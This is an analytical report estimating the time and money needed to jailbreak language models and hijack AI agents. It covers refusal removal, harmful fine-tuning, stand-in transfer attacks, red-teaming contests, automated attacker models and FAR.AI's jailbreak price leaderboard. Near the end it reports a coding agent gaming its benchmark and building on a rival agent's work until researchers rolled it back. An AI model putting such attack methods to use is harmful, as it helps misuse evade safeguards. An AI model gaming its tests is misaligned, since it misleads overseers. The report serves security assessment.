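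The time needed to break a closed model, relative to an open one, can vary a lot with the type of harm. On one closed model, Davies's team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and ten minutes for other kinds of harm. If removing an open model's refusals took 20 minutes, breaking the closed model would take about 15 times as long for biological misuse and half as long for other harms.

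### Willing but less capable

An attacker needs a model that is capable as well as compliant, and the strongest closed models are more capable than the open ones. The UK institute and its US counterpart, which is part of NIST, tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. One test used 41 tasks based on flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. NIST reports that K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5, according to Hadley.

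The gap is smaller for a real attacker than for the testers. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the closed American models were tested with their system-level safeguards off, while the public versions have them on. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. An attacker therefore has to choose between K3, which is weaker but will try, and a stronger model that may refuse. K3 scored 32% on the V8 tasks but never managed to run its own code, so it would be of little use to an attacker who needs full control of the target. It may well be the better choice for an intrusion that needs only the first 15 steps or so.

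Removing refusals can also damage a model. The loss on exams is small, at most 2.8 percentage points on MMLU across the 24 models that Hadetskyi and colleagues edited, but exams may not detect changes in judgement. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested edited models from two families on decisions that gave them no reason to refuse. The original models had refused none of 10,800 decisions, so the edit had no refusals to remove. The edited models still became more optimistic in both families, and their expressed confidence rose in one family and fell in the other. A criminal who relied on such a model for planning might get bad advice without noticing.

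Removing a model's refusals does not necessarily make it much better at a task. Young cites a study in which removing refusals raised unsafe compliance from 10% to 47% but raised the score on security tasks only from 46% to 50%. In that case, most of the attempts that the refusals had prevented would have failed anyway.

Some companies let customers fine-tune their closed models, which lets an attacker do more without access to the weights. *Illusory Safety* (2025), from FAR.AI, found that GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro were vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning through such services, as was an open model based on DeepSeek R1. Unlike the publisher of an open model, these companies can inspect the training data and close an attacker's account.

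### Developing an attack on a stand-in

An attacker who wants to use a closed model but can't fine-tune it may still be able to develop an attack prompt using an open one. This is useful if the prompt transfers, meaning it also works on the closed model.

Attacks can transfer between models because the models have a lot in common. Developers train them on much of the same public text and teach them to refuse in similar ways, sometimes using one model's answers to train another. Hughes and colleagues found that the requests that are hardest for one model also tend to be hardest for others. A prompt that exploits a weakness two models share has a good chance of working on both.

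A prompt that exploits a peculiarity of the stand-in will probably fail on the target model. GCG is especially prone to this because it picks its string by comparing small differences in one model's numerical outputs. A handwritten jailbreak works through its meaning, which any capable model can follow. The jailbreak that Struppek and colleagues found on social media had a 100% success rate on DeepSeek's next model, but this was an easy case, since the same company made both models and had apparently not trained the new one against a known attack. A closed system may also have filters that the stand-in lacks, which can easily catch a string of gibberish.

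To measure how well GCG attacks transfer, Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG on a stand-in model for up to ten steps per request and tried the resulting strings on Qwen3-8B, an open model that they treated as closed. The strings succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. Success rose over the first few steps and then levelled off. However, ten steps is a very short run for GCG, and strings from a full run of 500 steps might transfer better or worse.

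The paper identifies the stand-in model as Tulu 3 8B after DPO in its description of the experiment, but as Qwen2.5 0.5B in its results. The reported efficiency suggests that it was Qwen. On HarmBench, the transferred attack gained 0.0049 in success rate per TFLOP, so a 15% success rate corresponds to 0.15 ÷ 0.0049 ≈ 31 TFLOPs per request. One full GCG step takes about 21 TFLOPs on Qwen and about 220 on Tulu, so only Qwen is consistent with that figure.

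The 15% success rate depends partly on the choice of stand-in. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 both come from Alibaba and probably share much of their training data, so transfer to another company's model could be rarer. But the stand-in has only half a billion parameters, against the target's 8 billion, and a larger one might do better. Ehghaghi and colleagues also give no success rate for the same requests without a string, and Qwen3-8B may have answered some of those. They leave closed frontier models for future work, so 15% is at best a rough guide to what an attacker could expect from a commercial system with filters.

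### When a stand-in pays

If an attack takes S compute to develop on the stand-in and a share t of the attempts transfer, each success takes S/t compute on average. Using the stand-in is worthwhile when S/t is less than the compute needed for a success when attacking the target directly.

By Ehghaghi and colleagues' figures, a transferred success on HarmBench takes about 31 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 207 TFLOPs. They didn't run GCG directly on Qwen3-8B, but on the similar-sized Qwen2.5 7B it needed 400 TFLOPs per request to succeed on half the requests, or 800 per success. Using the stand-in therefore takes about a quarter of the compute, and would still take less than a direct attack at any transfer rate above about 4%. On JailbreakBench, the same calculation gives 550 TFLOPs for a transferred success and 964 for a direct one, a saving of about 43%.

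This comparison is useful to someone who has both sets of weights and wants to use less computation. An outsider attacking a closed model has to compare the stand-in with black-box attacks instead, and those need much less computation. On Qwen3 4B, a successful attack took about 42 TFLOPs with ready-made templates and 63 with PAIR.

A stand-in can still save calls to the target. If each call costs the attacker q, including the risk of losing the account, a transferred success costs (S + q)/t. An attack that searches on the target and needs K calls per success costs Kq, ignoring its other expenses. The stand-in is cheaper when

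K > (S + q) / (tq)

Suppose S is 34 cents, the idealised price of a full GCG run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and the transfer rate t is 15%. If a call costs half a cent and carries no risk of losing an account, a transferred success costs $2.30, so the stand-in is cheaper only if the direct attack needs more than 460 calls. If each harmful call carries a 1% risk of losing an account worth $20, the cost of a call rises by 20 cents and the threshold falls to about 18 calls, or about 45 if the transfer rate is only 6%. Policing accounts more strictly therefore makes stand-ins more attractive.

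| Cost of a target call | Transfer rate | Cost per transferred success | Stand-in pays if a direct attack needs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.005 | 15% | $2.30 | 460 calls |
| $0.205 | 15% | $3.63 | 18 calls |
| $0.205 | 6% | $9.08 | 44 calls |

Using a stand-in model is less efficient than the best black-box attacks, even if the search on the stand-in is assumed to take no compute. At a 15% transfer rate, it averages nearly seven target calls per success. ReNeLLM, which has a language model rewrite the request, needed fewer than four calls on the models that He and colleagues tested with HarmBench. The transfer rate would have to exceed 25% to match that. A stand-in makes more sense against targets on which rewriting and templates no longer work.

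Dividing by the transfer rate also assumes that the attacker will accept success on any request. Someone who wants the answer to one particular question can't count on seven tries being enough, because the requests that fail to transfer are probably the harder ones. The levelling-off that Ehghaghi and colleagues observed suggests that more strings from the same stand-in would help little with those requests.

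An attacker who spends $34 on 100 runs and finds a universal jailbreak, a single string that works on many requests, can spread that cost over every later request. The number of calls to the target model then matters far more than the price of the search.

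## Human hours, skill and automated attackers

A universal jailbreak spreads the effort of one search over many later requests. Most of the evidence on how hard it is to find one comes from people who search by hand, which mainly takes time.

### A 40-fold rise

The ten-minute and seven-hour jailbreaks that Davies described came from UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests in which an expert looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, jailbreaking the later model took about 40 times as long, and the two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

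The experts were AISI's own red-teamers, whose job is to pose as attackers and break safeguards. Davies, whose team does this work, says they have worked on it for two years with most of the leading developers. In its account of the test, AISI doesn't give the red-teamers' backgrounds or specify whether they had more access than an ordinary customer.

The two times are also for different tasks. The expert used a jailbreak that was already public on the earlier model, but had to find a new one for the later model. The 40-fold rise is therefore the difference between the time to reuse a jailbreak and the time to find one. If someone published the new jailbreak, the next attacker would probably need only minutes, at least until the developer blocked it.

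Each model was measured only once, so luck could explain part of the 40-fold rise. If an expert has the same chance of success in every minute of searching and needs 7 hours on average, one search in ten would finish within 45 minutes and one in ten would take more than 16 hours. Under this assumption, two equally hard models would produce a 40-fold rise only about 2% of the time, while a model ten times harder than the earlier one would produce it about 20% of the time. The later model was very probably harder to break, but the true ratio could be well below 40.

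At $100 an hour, the rate assumed earlier for an engineer, 10 minutes of work costs $17 and 7 hours costs $700. A novice's $1,000 budget covers either, if the novice can find a willing expert. AISI expects a novice working alone to need far longer.

The time also depends on the developer. Davies says some companies' latest models took the team about 30 minutes and others about five hours. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones.

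### A week of public attacks

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes two tests of filters that read a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. In one, a private test, 183 people spent over 3,000 hours in total looking for a single jailbreak that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions, for a prize of up to $15,000. Nobody succeeded, but the prototype filters blocked too many harmless requests to be practical.

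Anthropic then opened an improved version to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Three individuals and one team of two got detailed answers to all eight questions, but Anthropic judged only the team's jailbreak to be fully universal. Another was borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and the attacker had to supply parts of one answer. Anthropic had offered $10,000 for the first full set of answers and $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak, and paid $55,000 in total.

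At $100 an hour, the participants' time was worth $370,000, nearly seven times the prize money. The average participant spent about 11 hours, worth $1,100, while the prizes averaged $162 per participant. Most presumably took part out of curiosity, for the reputation or in the hope of a big prize, so the prize money is a poor guide to what the labour would cost.

The $370,000 would hire the whole crowd, including everyone who failed. An organised group with $1 million could afford that. The winning team's time was worth far less. If its two members had worked 12 hours a day for all seven days, their 168 hours would have been worth $16,800, less than their prize. Skilled individuals attacking on their own account don't have to pay wages, so they are limited by whether they can spare the weeks.

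Anthropic points out that the test was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. The average participant held nearly 900 chats, and on the live service Anthropic could have investigated users who kept setting off the filters.

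Anthropic's researchers later built a version of the filters that needs less compute. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, red-teamers spent over 1,700 hours on it, and no attack got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an undefended model's. This is limited evidence of improvement, because if universal jailbreaks turned up once per 3,700 hours on average, as in the public test, 1,700 hours would still produce none 63% of the time.

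### What total hours conceal

A skilled attacker can do in an hour what takes other people hundreds of hours. AISI's expert took about 7 hours to find a universal jailbreak, while Anthropic's crowd of testers took a combined 3,700. Differences in skill probably account for much of the gap, although the two systems may not have been equally hard to break and the tests had different standards for success.

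Counting total hours also doesn't distinguish 300 people who try for an hour each from one person who tries for 300 hours. The persistent attacker learns what triggers the filters, while most of the 300 repeat the same early failures. In Anthropic's public test, nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. If success had been equally likely on every day, the chance of all four coming in the last two days would have been less than 1%. Learning is one possible explanation, but participants also needed time to work through the levels, and Anthropic announced the prizes only on the third day. Still, an attacker with months available could continue from where most participants gave up.

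Anthropic gives 339 as both the number of participants and the number who passed the first question, so the total may leave out people who gave up before passing it.

The hours also exclude work that others had already published. AISI's 10-minute result depended almost entirely on such work, and the winners in Anthropic's test also used variations on well-known techniques. An attacker today has more published ideas to start from than one in 2023 did, though developers can train against the same ideas.

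Finally, one success is too few to give a reliable average. Even if successes did arrive at a constant rate, one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours would be statistically consistent with a true rate from one per 660 hours to one per 146,000 hours.

### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs public contests that produce far more successes. It launched the first in September 2024, when most targets were chatbots, according to Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026). Chief executive Matt Fredrikson recalled that attackers broke some Chinese open models within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but good attackers could usually break them within about a day.

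Later contests have targeted agents, which are models that can act through tools such as email or a web browser. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers a contest in which people tried to make agents break their rules in 44 simulated jobs. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a prompt injection contest. To succeed, participants usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and conceal it from the user.

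| | Agent contest, March–April 2025 | Prompt injection contest, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts per success | 29 | 31 |
| Prize money per success | $2.77 | $4.63 |

A success here means one forbidden action by one model, which is much less than a success in Anthropic's test. The averages also hide large differences between models. In the injection contest, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

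Neither study reports working hours, but Anthropic's participants averaged 81 chats an hour. At that pace, 200 attempts would take about two and a half hours and cost $250 in wages, and 12 attempts would take nine minutes and cost $15. Real attackers would need longer, because the contestants saw the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. An outsider would have to find out or guess these details.

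Successes in the injection contest rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants as a group weren't running out of ideas. Extra prize money would probably have bought more successes at about the same rate.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds of Gray Swan's injection contest in late 2025, early 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. In October, Gray Swan opened its largest contest so far, with $300,000 in prizes, more than seven times the late-2025 prize pool. The increase could reflect richer sponsors as well as harder targets.

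Fredrikson told Kahn that attacks on agents take much more technical expertise to set up than attacks on chatbots did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. But formal training seems to matter less than aptitude. The top performer in the original contests was a lawyer from Melbourne, and Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become "pretty competent without years and years of experience". A threat model that assumes skilled attackers have careers in computer security would leave out such people.

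### One find, many users

A few people account for a large share of the results in these contests, and others can reuse what they find. Dziemian and colleagues grouped nearly identical successful injections, and the largest group had 63, all from one participant. Together, these worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Anyone with a copy of one could have adapted it to a new scenario by changing a sentence or a few words.

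The attacks that are hardest to find also tend to work on the most models. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where 44% to 81% of them succeeded, depending on the model. Attacks that had broken one of the weakest models, Qwen3 VL 235B, never worked on Opus. An expert who breaks the best-defended model has therefore probably found an attack that also works on many of its competitors.

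Old attacks can also break newer models. After the agent contest, the organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. Most of the models, including two that had not been in the contest, broke nearly all the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts.

If a jailbreak took $370,000 of labour to find and 1,000 people used it, the average cost would be $370 per user. Users of a published jailbreak pay nothing towards finding it, but they may have to try it more than once, because an attack that worked once may fail the next time. Even on the Claude and GPT models, where Dziemian and colleagues found that at least half of the attacks worked again, a user might need two or three tries.

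A novice must also be able to use the answer. AISI warns that a model's compliance doesn't show that its information is accurate or that a novice could follow it. A novice with a borrowed jailbreak doesn't need skill at jailbreaking, but still needs to know enough chemistry to notice a wrong instruction.

### Language models as attackers

An attacker without a suitable jailbreak can ask another language model to look for one. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, gave four reasoning models instructions and a harmful goal. For each of 70 requests, each attacking model then held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models, without human help. Three models, two of which were also targets, rated the replies.

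The overall success rate of 97% means that on 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced the most harmful kind of answer. It isn't the share of conversations that succeeded. For an attacker who cares about a particular target, the rate for that model is more relevant. With four attackers trying, attacks succeeded on 90% of requests against DeepSeek-V3, 61% against GPT-4o and 3% against Claude 4 Sonnet. When the researchers asked for the harmful material directly, no target gave the most harmful kind of answer to more than about 4% of the requests.

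The choice of attacker model mattered almost as much. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90% of requests, while Qwen3 235B did so on only 13%. Qwen's messages often revealed its plan to the target, and sometimes switched from attacking the target to defending it.

The attackers' longer, more technical messages averaged 532 tokens, so a conversation with ten of them would cost about 8 cents at the price quoted earlier for Kimi K3. Hidden reasoning and rereading the conversation add to this, but the total is probably still under a dollar. A person paid $100 an hour would need to finish the same conversation in about half a minute to cost as little. The study had no human attackers, so we can't tell from it whether a skilled person would have got more out of Claude.

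### When the target is smarter than the attacker

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested how much an attack's success depends on the attacker's ability. They removed the refusals from 22 open models so that the models would agree to attack, and tried more than 600 attacker-target combinations. For each combination, they took the best of four attack methods, with up to 25 attempts per request.

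More capable attackers did better, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The researchers measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Their median curve is

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × [logit(a) − logit(t)] − 0.79

Here a and t are the attacker's and target's scores, and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. If both models score 80%, the predicted success rate is 31%. It falls to 8% if the attacker's score drops to 60%, and rises to 71% if the target's score drops to 60% instead.

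By this formula, someone attacking a model that scores 80% could raise their success rate from 8% to 31% by downloading a better attacker model, without any new skill. The target becomes less secure even though its developer has changed nothing, so Panfilov and colleagues advise developers to retest existing systems whenever a much stronger open model comes out.

They also use the curve to forecast that human attackers will become less effective. They treat a human red-teamer as an attacker with a fixed exam score of 89.8%, so predicted success falls as models pass that score. This forecast is the least convincing part of the study, because nobody has shown that exam scores predict a person's skill at jailbreaking. Among the attacking models, scores in social sciences such as psychology predicted success better than scores in science and engineering. This result is more consistent with the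 example of the lawyer from Melbourne than with a single general ranking.

A target model's capability is also a poor predictor of how well it resists human attackers. AISI found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness across the models in Gray Swan's agent contest. It attributes the strongest safeguards mainly to the effort developers put into them. Panfilov and colleagues' own data include four early Llama models that resisted much more capable attackers, probably because of heavy safety training.

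Specialised training can help the attacker as well. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes attacker models with only 1 billion parameters that learned to jailbreak much larger models. But Panfilov and colleagues note that attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer targets.

People still have some advantages over the automated attacks in this study. They carry what they learn from one request to the next, while each automated attack started afresh. Panfilov and colleagues also point to strategies discovered by people that work on many models and that automated methods don't naturally come up with. But they also cite research in which the most capable attacking models matched experienced red-teamers.

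### Puzzles that people solved and models didn't

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on 70 security puzzles. In each, the attacker has to write code and break into an AI system to recover a hidden string. The best of the 12 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 puzzles at least once in ten runs and succeeded in 47% of all its runs.

The models were much faster when they succeeded. People took an average of 41.6 hours on one easy puzzle that nine models solved in under 90 seconds. Dawson and colleagues report speed advantages of more than 5,000 times on hard puzzles, but the human times almost certainly include hours people spent asleep or at their ordinary jobs. The average for one puzzle is 2,440 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. The true advantage is probably still large, but these figures are not enough to calculate it.

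A successful run by Claude used about 15,000 tokens and a failed one about 87,000. Including the failures, each success took roughly 113,000 tokens. That would cost under $2 at Kimi K3's prices, or perhaps $10 if the provider charges in full for rereading the conversation at every step. Even $10 would pay for just six minutes of an expert's time at $100 an hour.

However, extra runs didn't help on some puzzles. No model solved a puzzle that 99 of 444 people had solved, or two harder ones that only seven of the people who tried them had solved. On average, the models succeeded in 32% of runs on easy puzzles and 2% on hard ones. These models date from early 2025 or before, so current models would presumably solve more of the puzzles.

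### Agents that write new attacks

*Claudini* (2026) tests whether coding agents can design new attacks, the most skilled part of the work. The researchers gave an agent more than 30 published gradient-based methods and their results, and had it write, test and revise new ones.

The agent's best method beat the published ones on both defended models in the study. It got 80% of harmful requests past an OpenAI model that screens messages for other systems, compared with 48% for the best published method. It succeeded every time against a 70-billion-parameter Meta model trained to resist prompt injection, although the agent had developed it on unrelated, smaller models. The best published method succeeded 82% of the time against the Meta model, even after automatic tuning.

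Each attack on the screening model had a budget of 3×10¹⁷ FLOPs, which would cost about 61 cents on the idealised H100 used earlier. Each attack on the larger model could use 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or about $2. Developing the method for the larger model took 100 experiments. If each used its full budget on all five training examples, the total was 5×10¹⁹ FLOPs, or about 35 hours of processor time costing roughly $100. Inefficient code could raise that cost tenfold, but the processor time would still cost only about as much as one to ten hours of an engineer's work. The coding agent's fees are extra.

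Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning already published ideas. The agent did much worse in a comparison where it started with only GCG and an internet connection. This dependence on human research limits an attacker less than it might, because the research is public and *Claudini* releases its new methods too.

The agents also needed some supervision. When one ran out of real improvements, it started gaming the test, for example by using longer strings than the rules allowed. Another found a rival agent on the same machines and tried to build on its solutions, so the researchers stopped the run and rolled it back to an earlier point. A novice might not notice that an agent's high scores did not carry over to new requests.

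Someone attacking a closed model would have to run these methods on a stand-in model, and *Claudini*'s tests don't measure how often the resulting strings would also work on the closed model.

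## Dollar prices measured on commercial systems

An attacker searching for a jailbreak on a closed commercial model pays for every request, so the provider's bill is part of the cost of the search. FAR.AI used these fees to compare four leading models in its AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026. Finding a universal jailbreak cost an average of about $58 on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one the same way would cost more than $14,000.

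### Testing 1,500 combinations

FAR.AI sorted more than 60 known jailbreak techniques into building blocks that a program could recombine. The program drew 1,000 combinations at random from hundreds of millions of valid ones, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 by hand. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), some of the building blocks came from public forums and code repositories, where anyone could find them in about 15 minutes.

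The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for specific technical information with little legitimate use, and the other half were less technical but openly harmful.

Running every combination on every request and all four models would have taken over two million calls, so FAR.AI tested in stages. It first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least four. It then tried these on 24 new requests and kept those that worked on at least half. Finally, it tried the remaining combinations on all 72 requests and counted a combination as a universal jailbreak for a given model and domain if it worked on at least 75%.

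The first stage cheaply discards weak combinations. A combination that works on 20% of requests has about a 6% chance of passing, while one that works on 75% has a 97% chance.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | Average fees for each | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | – | 0 |
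| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | – | 0 |

FAR.AI recorded results separately for each domain, so a combination that worked in three domains probably counts three times. The expert's choices produced 12 times as many universal jailbreaks per combination tested as random search did on Grok, and 26 times as many on Gemini. Expertise made no difference on the other two models.

These figures imply that the random search cost about $3,700 on Grok. It took at least 46,000 requests, including those needed to confirm the 63 successes, so each request cost roughly 8 cents. At that price, the expert's jailbreaks would have cost about $12 each, mostly to confirm that they worked.

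### How FAR.AI estimates the price of one jailbreak

The $58 average is for a search that continues after its first success. An attacker may need only one jailbreak, so FAR.AI also estimated the cost of finding the first. Its hypothetical attacker takes combinations in random order, tests each on eight requests, runs a longer test on any that work at least half the time, and stops at the first one to pass the longer test.

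The longer test takes 103 requests, including the first eight. This is the number needed to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of wrongly accepting the weaker one and a 20% risk of wrongly rejecting the stronger one. FAR.AI also marks down success rates below 90% before calculating the chance of passing, and gives no credit for rates of 50% or less.

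The estimated price is

c × [8 + 95s] × (V / W) × D

Here c is the average price of a request, s is the share of combinations that pass the first test, V is the number of combinations, and W is the number expected to pass both tests. D corrects for successful combinations that resemble one another.

Suppose a request costs 8 cents, 10% of 1,000 combinations pass the first test, and 13 would pass both. The attacker sends an average of 17.5 requests per combination, which costs $1.40, and tries about 77 combinations. If the 13 are all quite different, D is 1 and the price is $108 for about 1,350 requests.

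To calculate D, FAR.AI measures how many building blocks each pair of combinations shares. Ten equally good jailbreaks count as ten if they share nothing, but as only 1.8 if every pair overlaps by half, which raises the estimated price 5.5-fold. This correction is hard to justify for the attacker FAR.AI describes, because someone drawing at random from 1,000 combinations, ten of which work, will find the first after about 91 draws on average, whether or not the ten are alike. Similarity matters more to a developer, who may be able to block all ten with one fix.

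The estimates for each domain were:

| Model | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | $136 | $164 | $206 | none found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | $393 | $316 | $581 | none found |

The choice of measure can reverse the order of the domains. FAR.AI describes cyber as Grok's weakest domain because jailbreaks there cost an average of $24 each. In the table, however, cyber is the most expensive of the domains where FAR.AI found jailbreaks. Many of the cyber jailbreaks may be variations on the same idea, which would lower the average cost but raise D.

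The biology results also contradict the statement in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok that worked in every domain. The $58 is an average over jailbreaks that each worked in at least one domain, and FAR.AI's own estimates list no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok or Gemini.

### What no successes in 1,000 tries can establish

If a share p of all possible combinations are universal jailbreaks, the chance that 1,000 random combinations include none is (1 − p)^1000. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, or three in 1,000. More generally, if n random trials all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three.

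| True share that work | Chance of finding none in 1,000 | Average number tried before a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 100 |
| 1 in 333 | 5% | 333 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 10,000 |

FAR.AI can therefore be fairly confident that a random search of these combinations would take at least 333 tries on average. Universal jailbreaks could still exist. If 0.3% of just 100 million combinations worked, there would be 300,000 of them. The bound is also on the average cost, so some attackers would pay less. If one in 333 combinations worked, about a tenth of attackers would succeed within 35 tries.

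FAR.AI's bound of $14,200 for 333 tries looks too high. FAR.AI gives the same figure whether an attacker runs all 103 requests on every combination or starts with eight. Running all 103 implies a plausible 41 cents per request, but starting with eight would imply more than $5 per request if nearly every combination fails that first test.

Testing in stages should save the most money on models that resist nearly everything. On Gemini, it cut the estimated price of a chemical jailbreak from $3,300 to $307, but the lower bound for Claude and GPT did not change. Testing 333 combinations eight times each at 41 cents per request would cost about $1,100, which seems a better lower bound for an attacker who tests in stages.

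The $14,200 figure also applies to biology on Grok and Gemini, although the formula is supposed to use each model's own price per request. At Grok's price of 8 cents, testing 333 combinations eight times each would cost $213.

The difference affects which attackers a developer can rule out. On RAND's scale, $14,200 exceeds a skilled individual's $10,000 budget, while $1,100 barely exceeds a novice's $1,000. The difference also affects FAR.AI's headline claim of a more than hundredfold gap between models, which compares the $58 average with a bound calculated in a different way. With first-jailbreak estimates for both models, the gap is about sevenfold, from Grok's median price of $164 to $1,100. The true gap could be far larger, since $1,100 is only a lower bound, but the test doesn't establish a hundredfold one.

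### Errors by the judge

FAR.AI used three automatic checks to decide whether a response was harmful, relevant and detailed enough, and compared the results with human labels on 600 responses. The checks wrongly flagged 2.3% of the responses that people considered safe and missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks.

False alarms at that rate can't plausibly make a jailbreak look universal, which requires 54 successes out of 72 (75%). Missed successes are a bigger problem. If the judge misses 23.6% of successes regardless of the jailbreak, a jailbreak that works 90% of the time will appear to work about 69% of the time, below the threshold.

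In biology, the judge missed a third of successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would appear to work only 67% of the time on average and would usually fail the evaluation. The lack of biology jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini is therefore weaker evidence of security than it seems. Both models do have strong biology filters, however. Gemini's service blocked at least 97% of plain biology requests before they reached the model, and Grok's blocked more than 80%.

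The judge probably did better on the strongest jailbreaks than these averages suggest. It missed 27% of successes in explosives, yet FAR.AI still found universal jailbreaks there. The judge also seems to have missed few successes on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. After reviewing disputed cases, people found no successful jailbreaks in random samples of 100 responses each from two of the companies' earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

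### Fixed attacks and free tools

FAR.AI fixed the attack combinations in its test in advance, so the attacker never changed an attack in response to a refusal. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, which covers an interview with FAR.AI's chief, Adam Gleave, FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to refusals. It considered them too expensive at this scale because each needs its own search against the live model. FAR.AI also held back some attacks it knew about.

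An attacker who can afford only one search may still prefer an adaptive attack, especially against Claude or GPT, where fixed attacks failed. FAR.AI's bound doesn't cover this attacker's costs.

The prices are also too low because they leave out the cost of building FAR.AI's toolkit and the expert's labour. If building a similar toolkit took an engineer 500 hours at $100 an hour, it would cost $50,000, far more than the fees. At the same rate, and at five minutes for each of the 500 combinations, the expert's labour would have cost about $4,200, roughly as much as the fees for testing them on Grok. FAR.AI therefore treats its figures as a way to compare models and cautions that they aren't market prices.

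Fees can mislead even when used only to compare models. If a provider doubled its prices, its model would seem twice as hard to break, although an attacker would need the same number of requests as before.

Many attackers also don't need a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI sent each of the 360 requests ten times without any jailbreak. Grok gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of them, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude to none. At 8 cents per request, asking Grok ten times costs 80 cents, so someone who wants an answer to one of those 15 requests doesn't have to spend $58.

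### Newer models

FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as developers release new models, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still showed the July results on 11 November 2026. Tests of newer models mostly report success rates instead of prices. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduced an index that combines how readily a model refuses harmful requests, including under common jailbreak techniques, with how willingly it answers harmless ones.

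Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attack gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November. If every attempt had the same chance, an attacker would need an average of 71 attempts on Astra and 18 on Neon. This gap is much smaller than the one FAR.AI found between the two companies' earlier models, but the tests measure different things. A model can occasionally fail against many different attacks even if none of them works on 75% of requests.

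### The price of hijacking an agent

Prompt injection needs a different kind of price because the attacker usually wants an agent to take one particular action. *SecPO* (2026), which presents a training method for resisting injections, measured this price on AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs such as handling email and payments. For each of 80 examples, an automated attack combined and mutated injections, calling the target up to 800 times.

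The paper reports the average cost of only the successful attacks. The last column below also includes the failed attacks, assuming each used all 800 calls and cost as much per call as a successful one.

| Target | Success rate | Average calls per successful attack | Average cost of a successful attack | Cost per success, including failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B, no added defence | 81.3% | 26 | $0.88 | about $7 |
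| Same model with Meta-SecAlign | 78.8% | 109 | $5.92 | about $18 |
| Same model with SecPO | 8.8% | 227 | $34.90 | about $1,300 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.3% | 164 | $8.64 | about $340 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 70 | $2.68 | about $6 |

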